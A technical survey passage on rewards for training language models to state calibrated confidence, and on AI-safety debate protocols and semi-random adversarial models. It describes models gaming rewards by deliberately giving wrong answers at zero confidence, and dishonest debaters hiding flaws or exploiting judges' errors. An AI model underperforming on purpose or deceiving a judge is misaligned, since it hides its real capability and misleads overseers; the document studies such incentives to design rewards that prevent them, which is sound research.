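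The model learns to predict whether the grader will accept its answer. If a grader rejects one right answer in ten and never accepts a wrong one, a model that is 90% sure of its answer does best by stating 81% confidence. Damani and colleagues found that grading errors on mathematics problems can also make training unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers. Grading errors are a kind of noise that developers want to remove.

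### Failing on purpose

Proper scoring rules favour predictable events, and here the model can influence the event being predicted, which is whether its own answer is right. It can easily make this predictable by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong, though it usually can't guarantee a right one.

Suppose the model has a 60% chance of answering correctly. If the reward is only the negative Brier score, giving its best answer with 60% confidence earns −0.24 on average. Giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, the highest possible reward. The stated confidence is accurate in both cases, so properness does not prevent the model from concealing how well it could have answered.

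A model can avoid the penalty for uncertainty by deliberately giving an answer that is certain to be wrong. In the earlier example, a small lie had a similar effect by making all later coin tosses predictable. Random grading errors wouldn't prevent this. If the grader accepted 5% of deliberately wrong answers, the model could report 5% confidence and lose only 0.0475 on average.

The extra 1 for a right answer does close it. The honest attempt now earns 0.36 and the deliberate failure still earns 0. Since an honest attempt earns p², it never earns less than failing. (The corrected confidence error for test sets similarly adds a charge for wrong answers.)

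Adding 1 to the logarithmic score for correct answers doesn't always make an honest attempt the best choice. With a 60% chance of being right, an honest attempt earns −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns 0. Failing on purpose is better at any chance below about 65%. The expected reward can also fall as the model improves, from −0.23 at a 10% chance of being right to −0.31 at 27%.

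In the table, a deliberate failure at zero confidence always earns 0.

| Reward | Honest attempt, 60% chance | Honest attempt, 20% chance | Failing pays below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.60 | 0.20 | Never |
| Brier only | −0.24 | −0.16 | 100% |
| Correctness plus Brier | 0.36 | 0.04 | Never |
| Correctness plus double Brier | 0.12 | −0.12 | 50% |
| Correctness plus log | −0.07 | −0.30 | 65% |

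### Which rewards can't be gamed

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out exactly which rewards avoid this problem. They let a right answer with confidence c earn any smooth function f(c), and a wrong one any smooth function g(c). Two conditions make honest confidence optimal. As confidence rises, f must never fall and g must never rise, and their rates of change must balance:

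c × f′(c) + (1 − c) × g′(c) = 0.

The third condition is that, as the confidence approaches zero, f must be at least as large as g. This means that at zero confidence, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one.

To see why this is enough, consider the expected reward of an honest attempt with a chance p of success, p × f(p) + (1 − p) × g(p). Under the first two conditions, its slope at p is f(p) − g(p), which is smallest at p = 0 because f never falls and g never rises. If the slope isn't negative at p = 0, a better chance of being right never lowers the expected reward. If it is negative there, the expected reward falls at first, so a model with a low enough chance of success does better by failing on purpose.

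For the Brier score with a bonus b for a right answer, the third condition is b − 1 ≥ 0, so a bonus of 1 is just large enough. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero, so no bonus is large enough. A lower limit on confidence solves this. Tan and colleagues allowed 101 confidence values, the lowest about 0.5%. On that scale, a bonus of 1 is enough if the logarithmic score has a weight of about 0.19.

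None of these conditions requires a minimum amount of uncertainty. Coarse confidence values also do little harm. Tan and colleagues prove that if a model can report only whole percentages, its optimal report is the one just above or just below its true chance of being correct.

### Abstention thresholds

Another approach lets the model say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model, as part of each question, to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a mistake loses t/(1 − t). The penalty is 3 for a threshold of 75% and 9 for a threshold of 90%. Answering then earns

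p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is positive exactly when p is above t.

Ordinary grading is the case t = 0, where a guess is never worse than an abstention. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later paper, shows how this grading can favor a model that makes more errors. On a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained more and made far fewer errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues also tested a safeguard on four leading models, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. This reduced errors in all four models, but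 it also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

A single threshold reveals only whether a model's confidence is above or below it. Averaging over thresholds recovers the whole probability. Suppose the model states its confidence c before it knows the threshold. The scorer then draws t evenly between 0 and 1, and treats the response as an abstention if c is below t. Kalai and colleagues give an equivalent scale on which a right answer earns 1, an abstention t and a mistake 0. On this scale, the average reward over all thresholds is

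right answer: 1/2 + [1 − (1 − c)²]/2

wrong answer: 1/2 − c²/2.

This equals half the reward that Damani and colleagues use, plus 1/2. Their reward is therefore equivalent to an exam with a randomly chosen threshold, although the scorer can use the formula without drawing a threshold.

The average also depends on how the rewards are scaled. If mistakes instead lose t/(1 − t) and abstentions earn 0, the same even average gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. This version gives high thresholds more weight, so it penalizes overconfidence more heavily. For a model with a 50% chance of being right, reporting 70% lowers the expected reward by 0.055, while reporting 30% lowers it by 0.032. Under the Brier version, both lower it by 0.04.

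Tan and colleagues prove that these two rewards belong to one family. Every reward that meets their three conditions is a weighted average of threshold exams, plus a fixed amount for a right answer and a fixed amount for a wrong one. Conversely, every reward of this form meets the conditions if the fixed amount for a right answer is at least as large as the one for a wrong answer.

### When training finds the escape

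The theory shows when failing earns a model more reward, but training might never produce that behavior. Tan and colleagues tested this by training small models with different rewards. Their main model was Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, and they repeated some runs with Qwen 3 (4 billion) and a small Gemma 4 model. The BigMath and DeepMath-103K datasets contain mathematics problems. HotpotQA contains factual questions that require combining several supplied passages, and a modified version removes two passages at random, which makes some questions much harder. The table gives the accuracy of the Qwen 2.5 model after training. The last row is the equally weighted average of thresholds with penalties for mistakes.

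| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | Full HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| Brier only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness plus log | 27.5% | 0% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |
| Correctness plus double Brier | 31.9% | 0% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Correctness plus Brier | 31.2% | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
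| Averaged thresholds | 31.7% | 33.1% | 61.1% | 19.2% | 64.4% |

With the Brier score alone, the model stopped giving correct answers altogether. With the two rewards whose bonus was too small, accuracy on the modified HotpotQA was lower than with training on correctness alone, and the gap was largest on hard questions, where the reward most favors failing. In some cases the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Developers could miss this if they looked only at overall accuracy, which might still rise during training.

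The model didn't always learn to fail deliberately, even when that earned a higher reward. On BigMath's hard problems, it was right about a third of the time. At that rate, under a reward of correctness plus a double-weighted Brier term, honest attempts earn about −0.11 on average and deliberate failures earn 0, yet accuracy barely fell.

Damani and colleagues also had mixed results with correctness plus log. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on an artificial task with real outcome noise. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options, and could either guess the next draw or give an invalid answer. Even good guesses are usually wrong on this task, and the model learned to give the invalid answer with zero confidence on nearly every question. With correctness plus Brier, it guessed properly and was right 34.4% of the time, with a calibration error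 of only 0.02. However, when they trained the same model on their modified version of HotpotQA, correctness plus log didn't lead to deliberate failure. They suggest the outcome depends on the questions and the size of the model.

### Accuracy and calibration after training

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained models on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight passages. A third of the questions came with both passages needed to answer them, a third with one and a third with neither. They then tested the models on 1,000 questions with all the necessary passages, and on six other datasets of trivia, mathematics, science and common-sense questions. Calibration error here is the ECE per answer, computed with ten bins.

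| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Correctness plus log | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |
| Half credit for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.31 | 54% | 0.35 |

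The Brier term nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Giving half credit for abstaining sets a single confidence threshold at 50%, and it taught the model much less about its confidence. Another option is to train first for correctness and then apply the Brier score only to the part of the response that discusses and states the confidence. Since this second stage doesn't reward changes to the answer, the model kept its accuracy, but its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.08.

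Part of the improvement came from lower confidence overall. A model that gave 62.1% confidence for every answer would also have a calibration error of 0, and its Brier score would be about 0.235. The trained model scored 0.21, against 0.37 after training on correctness alone, so it did learn to distinguish stronger answers from weaker ones, but only modestly. More directly, a randomly chosen right answer had a 69% chance of getting higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% would mean that confidence contained no useful information.

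The effect of the Brier term varied with the model. It lowered the HotpotQA calibration error from 0.38 to 0.09 with OLMo 2 (7 billion parameters), but only from 0.36 to 0.23 with Qwen 3 (8 billion). Tan and colleagues likewise found that training on correctness alone left their smaller models the most overconfident, and that rewards that penalise overconfidence more heavily generally made them less so.

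### The gap between the optimum and the trained model

The theorems describe the response with the highest expected reward for a model with a given chance of being right. They don't show that training will produce that response, or that the model will learn to answer as well as it would have under a different reward. In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, averaged thresholds reduced accuracy on DeepMath's easy problems from 53% to 33%, although this reward can't be gamed.

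The cause is unclear, but it may be that these rewards provide little incentive to make a serious attempt at hard questions. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem. A serious attempt earns 0.02 more on average than failing under correctness only, but 0.0004 more under correctness plus Brier and about 0.0002 more under averaged thresholds. Serious attempts are still optimal, but randomness in training can easily obscure such small differences.

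Scoring several answers at once strengthens this incentive. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) had a model list three different answers with a confidence for each. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average of the three Brier scores, so each Brier score has a weight of 1/3. An answer with a 2% chance of being right then adds about 0.013 to the expected reward, more than thirty times as much as under the original reward. On programming problems, the model's first answer was right 48% of the time, compared with 27% for a model trained to give one answer. On medical cases, training for three answers raised the average number of correct diagnoses per set from 0.65 to 0.77 but lowered the accuracy of the first diagnosis from 55% to 43%.

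Asking for several answers can also make a model's beliefs more consistent. Damani and colleagues sampled different answers to the same question from their single-answer model. On HotpotQA, the model's confidences in competing answers added up to about 100%, as they should when only one can be right, but the total was often higher on other datasets. A reward that scores one answer at a time doesn't depend on this total. Puri and colleagues also reward the model for keeping the total to at most 100% when a question has only one right answer.

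### Unfamiliar questions

A reward can correct overconfidence only on the questions used in training, so calibration on other kinds of question depends on how well the model generalises. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the model that Damani and colleagues trained on correctness plus Brier was right only 12.1% of the time. Its calibration error was 0.34, far better than the 0.88 after training on correctness alone. But a model that always gave its confidence as 12% would have had a better Brier score, about 0.11 compared with the trained model's 0.24.

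Good calibration on unfamiliar questions can also be accidental. The model trained on correctness alone almost always stated 85–100% confidence. This made it look well calibrated on a common-sense dataset where it was right about 90% of the time. Damani and colleagues call this match between confidence and accuracy a spurious correlation.

The newest follow-up, *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026), confirms that the problem persists. Lee and Lee trained models on mathematics and tested them on six datasets from other domains, including trivia. The calibration errors were as follows.

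| Reward | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Qwen 3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Threshold-based reward | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| RL-ARC | 0.16 | 0.17 |

RL-ARC requires the model to state a second number, its confidence in its reasoning. It penalizes any difference between the two confidences when the answer is right, and high confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. For both Qwen models, accuracy on the mathematics tests stayed close to the level reached by training on correctness alone. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, training on correctness plus Brier lowered accuracy by seven percentage points, and RL-ARC lowered it by three.

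With the extra penalties, the RL-ARC reward is no longer proper. The model can reduce the expected penalty for wrong answers by lowering its confidence in its reasoning, but it then has to lower its confidence in the answer to keep the two close. For example, if both penalties have a weight of 0.5, a model with a 60% chance of being right does best by reporting about 54%. Some of the improvement on unfamiliar questions may therefore come from a built-in bias towards caution, which helps models that are overconfident there. The results for Qwen 2.5 fit this explanation. On unfamiliar questions, RL-ARC lowered the calibration error from 0.20 to 0.16, but the chance that a right answer got a higher confidence than a wrong one stayed at 54%.

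### Memorised answers

Training a model repeatedly on the same questions could remove the ignorance that makes its confidence informative. Suppose a model has trained on 1,000 questions so often that it knows every answer. Its honest confidence is then always 100%. On these questions, a model that reports 100% only when it knows the answer would earn the same reward as one that reports 100% for everything, the maximum of 1 per question. If both then got 60% of new questions right, the first could average 0.36 per question by reporting 60%, while the second would average 0.20.

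Honesty is still optimal on questions whose answers the model has memorised, where there is neither outcome noise nor ignorance. But these questions provide no examples of uncertainty to learn from. To teach a model when to state 60% confidence, developers need questions that it sometimes gets wrong.

Damani and colleagues trained the model on each question only once, so it had little opportunity to memorise the questions at this stage. For mathematics, they also left out problems that a Llama model of similar size solved more than 70% of the time. The model could still have memorised answers from its original training text, and the mathematics dataset includes problems from widely published benchmarks. The low calibration error on new HotpotQA questions shows that a single pass can teach confidence that carries over to similar questions. It doesn't show what many passes over the same questions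 would do.

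## Two models debating before a judge

All the schemes so far compare a model's report with an outcome or an answer key, but many tasks have neither. If a model drafts a long contract, checking every clause could take an expert weeks, and the first sign of a mistake may be a lawsuit. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two models argue about such work before a human judge, who picks the winner. Training rewards the models for winning. They hoped that a judge who couldn't do the task could still settle a dispute about one small part of it.

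In this setting, the right answer is the one the judge would reach by examining every step, and an honest debater defends that answer. This differs from reporting a sincere belief, because if the judge is wrong about some step, the debate rewards a debater for agreeing with the mistake.

### What "honesty wins" means

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) states this goal as a theorem. One model, the defender, claims that the answer to a question is yes, and the other, the critic, disputes it. Honesty wins if an honest model, whether defending a true claim or disputing a false one, wins more than half the time whatever its opponent does. The honest model must do this with not much more computation than solving the problem takes, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

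Suppose first that the judge always gives the same answer to the same question. The defender writes out all T steps of its argument, and the critic names one step that it says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. If the claim is true, the defender can write an argument without mistakes, so any step the critic names will be correct. If the claim is false, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest critic can find it by working through the argument. The honest debater therefore always wins, and the judge makes only one decision, however long the argument is.

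This guarantee doesn't require noise, and adding noise improves it little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of a debate the judge has to read if the debaters have unlimited computing power. For a calculation with a million elementary operations, 23 bits are enough: 20 to learn which operation the critic disputes and 3 to check it. The paper also shows that letting the judge make random choices doesn't reduce how much the judge has to read for the broad class of problems that debate can decide efficiently.

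### When the judge's answers vary

Human judges don't always agree with each other or with themselves. In an example from the 2023 paper, a model reviews the research on caffeine and learning and has to leave out studies with clear flaws. The defender states the probability that a rater would call a particular study flawed, say 75%. The two models then together draw a random number that neither can control, to decide whether the argument continues as if the study were flawed. If the critic thinks 75% is wrong, it stops the debate and many raters answer the question. The defender wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

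If claims only have to be "close enough", a defender can make a very small error at every step, because no practical number of the judge's answers can reveal it. Over a long argument, these errors add up. Suppose a plan passes only if the judge approves each of its 20,000 steps, and the judge approves each step with 99.99% probability. The whole plan would then pass only 14% of the time, so the right answer is no. A defender who puts every probability at 100% makes the plan seem certain to pass, although each claim is off by only 0.0001. Even if the judge reviewed a disputed step 10,000 times, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no rejections.

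Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore add a Lipschitz condition, which limits how far such errors can spread. For some number K,

change in the probability of a final yes ≤ K × largest change in the probability of any single answer.

For the plan above, K is at least 8,600. If the plan instead needed only a majority of 20,000 judgments, each favourable with probability 2/3, K would be about 6, because the probabilities would have to fall by 1/6, to 1/2, to overturn the result.

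Under this condition, the protocol gives the right answer at least 60% of the time, and the majority result of 101 debates is right about 98% of the time. The number of judgments needed for a disputed step is proportional to K², regardless of the argument's length. This saves work compared with judging all T steps only if K is well below √T, which is about 141 for a plan with 20,000 steps. The constants are also large enough that, even with K = 1, the protocol as written requires about 20 million judgments of the disputed step, though a tighter proof could presumably lower this.

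Randomness in the judge's answers makes honesty harder to guarantee. If the judge is consistent, a single answer settles the dispute, and the defender's argument does not need to be robust.

### A flaw that neither side can find

Both protocols require the defender to write out the whole argument in steps that a human could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written-out argument can be too long to produce even when the model's own reasoning is short. The alternative is to expand only part of the argument. The defender splits its claim into a few subclaims, the critic picks one to dispute, the defender splits that one, and so on until the judge can decide. But this requires the critic to know where the mistake is before it has seen the details.

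In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can exploit this with an "obfuscated argument". Suppose a number is the product of two primes so large that neither debater can find them. The defender claims that the number is prime, divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 1,000 ranges, and claims that each one contains no factor. Exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false. Both debaters know from quick tests that the number isn't prime, so they know that the argument has a flaw, but neither knows where. The critic can only guess, and it loses 999 debates out of 1,000.

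Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work, since a judge could learn that factors are hard to find. But when they had people debate physics questions, they seemed able to construct arguments of this kind for every question they studied. The judge can't just reject long arguments in which every step matters, because honest arguments for the same questions often looked like that too. A dishonest critic can also attack a correct argument by insisting that it must have a flaw somewhere.

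They had already dealt with a related problem with a proper scoring rule. Suppose an honest debater gives a claim a 98% chance and a dishonest one gives it 99.99%. If the debater who gave the truth a higher probability wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Under the logarithmic score, the honest debater scores 0.086 higher on average. The scoring rule rewards debaters for admitting uncertainty about a claim, but it doesn't help them find a hidden flaw.

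### Estimating instead of searching

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol in which nobody has to find the flaw in an argument. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator states the probability that the answer is right. The prover receives a small initial reward that depends on how much the estimator agrees. The prover then splits its claim into q subclaims, and the estimator gives a probability for each. The prover picks the subclaim whose probability looks most wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and then splits that subclaim. After d rounds of splitting, the judge decides whether the last subclaim is true.

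The prover's later rewards are bets against the estimator. In each round, the protocol compares the estimator's probability for the current claim with the probability implied by the estimator's new estimates. At the end, it compares the last probability with the judge's answer. The prover gains the difference if it correctly predicted the direction of the difference, and loses that amount otherwise.

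Suppose the prover splits its claim into ten subclaims, then splits each of those into ten, and does so once more. This makes 1,000 possible final claims, and exactly one of them is false. The original claim depends on all of them, so it is false too. The estimator has this information but can't locate the flaw. It assigns each subclaim a 90% probability of being true in the first round, 99% in the second and 99.9% in the third. These probabilities are consistent, so the prover can win only on the final claim. If the prover bets that 99.9% is too low, it gains 0.001 on a true claim and loses 0.999 on the false one. The prover can't locate the false claim either, so it gains nothing on average.

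For every prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to an amount proportional to the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a small allowance. The estimator needs about 8^q times as much computation as the prover, where q is the number of subclaims. For ten subclaims that factor is about a billion, so q has to be small. The proof builds the estimator by correcting its probabilities wherever the prover could tell them from the truth. Nobody could run this procedure, because it requires the true answers. The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training will find it.

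### The stability assumption

A dishonest estimator can use the same numbers against a correct argument. Suppose all 1,000 final claims are true, but the estimator argues that the conclusion is false and again gives 90%, 99% and 99.9%. The prover can safely bet that 99.9% is too low, but wins only 0.001. The estimator is completely wrong about the conclusion, but loses almost nothing because its error is spread across so many claims.

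The protocol therefore guarantees an honest prover its reward only if the argument is stable, which means that small errors in the subclaims can't add up to a large error in the conclusion. In symbols, let z be the true answers to the subclaims and M(z) the conclusion they imply. A step of the argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε above 0 and every random set of answers z′ in which each answer is wrong with probability at most ε,

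P[M(z′) ≠ M(z)] ≤ ρ × ε.

The errors in z′ may be correlated in any way. (The first version of the paper defined stability differently, which led to an error in the main theorem. A revision of July 2026 corrected it.)

The table shows ρ for a conclusion that rests on 99 studies.

| Conclusion requires | Studies in favour | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| A majority | 66 | 3.9 |
| A majority | 55 | 9.2 |
| A majority | 50 | 50 |
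| All of them | 99 | 99 |

In the first row, 17 of the 66 favourable studies have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If the 17 are chosen at random, each favourable study has a 26% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is always wrong, which makes it 3.9 times as likely to be wrong as any one of those studies. In the last two rows, one wrong study is enough, and it could be any of 50 or 99 studies respectively.

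To counter thinly spread errors, the protocol multiplies the stakes by ρ in each round. An honest prover that has a stable argument and can answer all of its own subclaims then expects a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. In the example with three rounds, every step needs all ten subclaims, so ρ is 10. If the designers had set the stakes for ρ = 4, the prover would expect 1/256, or about 0.004, with an honest estimator but only 0.001 with a dishonest one. With the stakes set for ρ = 10, the prover expects 0.0001 with an honest estimator, so the estimator no longer gains by lying. But that reward is so small that training would need thousands of debates to detect it.

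If every argument for a true claim is unstable, an honest prover may lose. A prover arguing for a false claim still earns nothing on average against a good estimator, so the protocol rejects some correct answers to avoid rewarding wrong ones.

### How far the likeness to smoothing goes

Stability resembles the smoothed setting, in which an adversary can't set a probability exactly. Both assumptions exclude problems whose answer depends on tiny, exactly placed differences, such as a difference many decimal places down between probabilities in the binary-search environment, or one false claim among a thousand in a debate.

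But smoothing is an assumption about the world, and its random shifts defeat the adversary. Random errors don't make an argument stable. If each of 1,000 claims has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, an argument that needs all of them holds only 37% of the time. The prover has to find a different argument, and the protocol gives it a reason to do so. The effect of a weak assumption also differs. Under subsampled step calibration, a far smaller perturbation weakens the guarantee only modestly, whereas in a three-round debate, raising ρ from 4 to 40 makes the reward for honesty 10,000 times smaller.

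Stability is needed because the debaters have too little computing power to find a flaw that already exists. The need doesn't come from noise in the judge's answers either, because the theorem assumes a consistent judge.

*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum note, explains why supporting each subclaim with more evidence may not make an argument more stable. If several sources share a blind spot, they are wrong together, and a majority vote among them is no more reliable than one source. Even if the correlation between their errors is only 0.01, no number of sources is worth more than 100 independent ones. The note concerns the original version of the theorem. The corrected definition already allows for correlated errors, but using it doesn't make the evidence more reliable.

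### Whether another protocol could do without stability

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows that stability is the same as fractional block sensitivity, a quantity that computer scientists already used to study how many questions it takes to check a proof. The paper uses this result to design a simpler protocol. The defender splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The critic calculates ρ for this argument, and the defender loses at once if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

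If the conclusion is false, the false subclaims must together be enough to overturn it, and the critic picks one of them with a probability of at least 1/ρ. Over d rounds, the critic catches the lie with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. If each of three levels rests on 66 of 99 studies, that probability is at least 1/64, so 300 debates are enough to expose a lie 99% of the time. Checking everything would require judging 970,299 final claims. If each level rests on 50 of 99 studies, reaching the same 99% can take about 576,000 debates.

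The critic doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, but its choice must be unpredictable, because a defender who could foresee it would put the lies elsewhere. Random subsets play a similar role in SSCE, where the scorer supplies the noise. The new protocol also improves on the prover-estimator one by working on each individual question instead of on average, and by not requiring an honest debater to adapt its strategy to its opponent's.

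The protocol still needs stability, though, and Li and colleagues prove that any similar protocol does too. If the final claims are all distinct and the only way to learn the judge's view of a claim is to ask, then any method that is right 95% of the time needs at least 0.9 × ρ^d questions, where ρ is the sensitivity at every step. Avoiding this limit would require some known structure in the judge's answers. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) replaces the two debaters with a single prover. According to Li and colleagues, one version of this method needs the result to survive errors in a small share of the judge's answers, which is a special case of a limit on ρ. The other version assumes that the answers follow a simple algebraic formula, which is hard to imagine for human judgment.

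### What experiments have tested

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator with the prover-estimator protocol. Both started as copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and they debated reading-comprehension questions about long passages for up to 100 rounds of training. Stronger models judged the debates. The debates failed to produce truthful reasoning. The models either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play.

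Guan and Hou conclude that the honest equilibrium exists in theory but that this kind of training doesn't reach it. They argue that the small scale isn't the only cause, but an experiment with such a small model can't settle that. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. The experiment also doesn't test the stability assumption. Guan and Hou imitated stability by having the judge check each final claim several times and taking the majority answer. This makes the judge's answer on that claim more reliable, but the conclusion may still depend on every subclaim.

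Simpler forms of debate have done better. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model advises the judge, on problems in code, logic and mathematics. Debate helped only when the judge was capable enough, for example when Claude Opus 4.5 judged debates by Opus 4.6, or when a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters judged one with 122 billion. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that models trained through debate exploited flaws in an AI judge's scoring less than models trained on ordinary AI feedback. Its tasks had answers that a computer could check, and it left "fuzzy" tasks, for which debate would be most useful, to later work.

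The judge's systematic errors may be a bigger obstacle than its random ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites theoretical work in which systematic errors by the judge let dishonest debaters win. Asking the same judge again averages out random errors, but systematic errors recur, and a debater can learn to exploit them during training. Juries of different judges may reduce this risk, as long as the judges don't all make the same mistakes.

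## Deployed systems that face ordinary and hostile questions

The guarantees so far cover environments that an adversary controls throughout or in which noise affects every event. An assistant with millions of users faces neither, because most of its questions come from people who want an answer and some come from people who want it to fail. Computer scientists have studied such mixtures in other problems since 1990, using the semi-random models mentioned earlier.

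### Changes that look helpful

The early work concerned colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no link joins two points of the same colour. A school solves the same problem when it fits its exams into three time slots so that no student has two at once. In *Some Tools for Approximate 3-Coloring*, Blum let an adversary decide which points to link, but each decision had a small chance of being reversed.

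Feige's *Introduction to Semi-Random Models* describes a later model by Blum and Spencer, in which the points belong to three hidden groups of equal size, one for each colour. A random process first links each pair of points from different groups with a fixed probability, and the adversary may then add more links between groups. These extra links look helpful because they are consistent with the hidden colouring and can only rule out wrong colourings.

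Extra links can't hurt Blum and Spencer's own algorithm. If two points are both linked to the same two neighbours, and those neighbours are linked to each other, then the neighbours use up two of the three colours and the two points must share the third. The algorithm merges such points until only three are left, and extra links never prevent a merge.

But other algorithms fail. Suppose each pair of people in a network of 10,000 has a 50% chance of knowing each other, except that 1,000 people form a hidden group of mutual strangers. Members know about 4,500 people and everyone else knows about 5,000, so anyone can find the group by picking the 1,000 people with the fewest acquaintances. Now an adversary introduces each member to 1,500 more outsiders. The members are still strangers to each other, and outsiders are even less likely to fit into the group. But members now know about 6,000 people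 and outsiders about 5,170, so the same method picks only outsiders. Feige explains that such changes also defeat a more sophisticated method based on eigenvalues. A method based on an upper limit for the group's size still works, because extra links can only lower the limit.

Feige and Kilian's models give the adversary similar powers. *Multisection in the Stochastic Block Model using Semidefinite Programming* (2015) uses a version in which the task is to divide a network into its communities, and the adversary may remove links between communities and add links within them. In Feige and Kilian's model of hidden groups of strangers, the adversary may also rearrange all the links among people outside the group. McKenzie, Mehta and Trevisan point out in *A New Algorithm for the Robust Semi-Random Independent Set Problem* that the adversary can then create a larger group of strangers elsewhere.

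Feige studies these models mainly because they expose algorithms that over-fit to one kind of random input. They can also show which randomness an algorithm needs. In *On the effect of randomness on planted 3-coloring models*, David and Feige (2016) let an adversary choose the network but kept the hidden colouring random, and then did the reverse.

A small region without noise can be enough to make a problem hard to solve. Blum and Spencer proved that with four or more colours and groups of very unequal size, the colouring problem can become NP-hard, so no efficient method solves it unless P equals NP. The adversary hides a hard puzzle in groups so small that there are probably no random links between them.

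### Removing noise from forecasts

Making uncertain events certain can greatly increase how much a forecaster gains by lying, even though the change looks helpful. Under ECE, lying can improve the score on 10,000 fair coin tosses by at most a constant factor. Suppose an adversary replaces the last 1,000 tosses with 500 events that are certain to happen and 500 that are certain not to. The honest error falls slightly, from about 40 to about 38, but a dishonest forecaster can now cancel the error from the earlier tosses and get a total error of practically 0.

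The subsampled smooth calibration error (SSCE) avoids this problem. Haghtalab and colleagues proved that the gain from lying is at most a constant factor in every environment whose outcomes don't react to the reports.

No published truthfulness theorem for calibration measures appears to use a semi-random model in which a result is first generated at random and an adversary then alters part of it. Feige also counts smoothed analysis as semi-random, and the theorem of Qiao and Zhao fits that broader definition, but its noise affects every event. The closest result concerns peer prediction, which pays people based on how their reports compare with other people's when there is no answer key. In *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds*, Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang design payments that make honesty an approximate equilibrium in crowds where some people respond to incentives and others may collude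 to disrupt the system. However, the adversaries in their model submit false reports, while an assistant's hostile users choose the questions.

### A few hostile rounds among many

The following derivation extends Qiao and Zhao's argument to a mixture of ordinary and hostile rounds. It is not a theorem in their paper.

Suppose nature draws the probability of each of T events as in the c-smoothed setting, where no narrow range of probabilities is very likely. For up to m of these events, an adversary may look at the draw and replace it with any probability before the outcome occurs. The forecaster learns the final probability and reports it.

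At any threshold, the sum of x − r in the step calibration error has an ordinary part and a hostile part. The hostile part has at most m terms, none of them larger than 1 in size, so

honest step calibration error ≤ smoothed bound + m.

Qiao and Zhao's proof still covers the ordinary rounds. It requires honest errors to average zero, which they do because the adversary can't base its choice of which rounds to replace on their outcomes. If it could wait for the outcomes, it could replace only the rounds whose events didn't happen, and honest forecasts for the remaining rounds would look too low. The proof also requires that few probabilities fall in any narrow interval, and removing rounds can't increase that number.

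Over T rounds, chance alone produces an error of order √T, which is 100 for 10,000 rounds. About 100 hostile rounds, or 1% of the total, therefore add as much to the bound as chance does. That share falls to 0.1% for a million rounds and 0.01% for 100 million.

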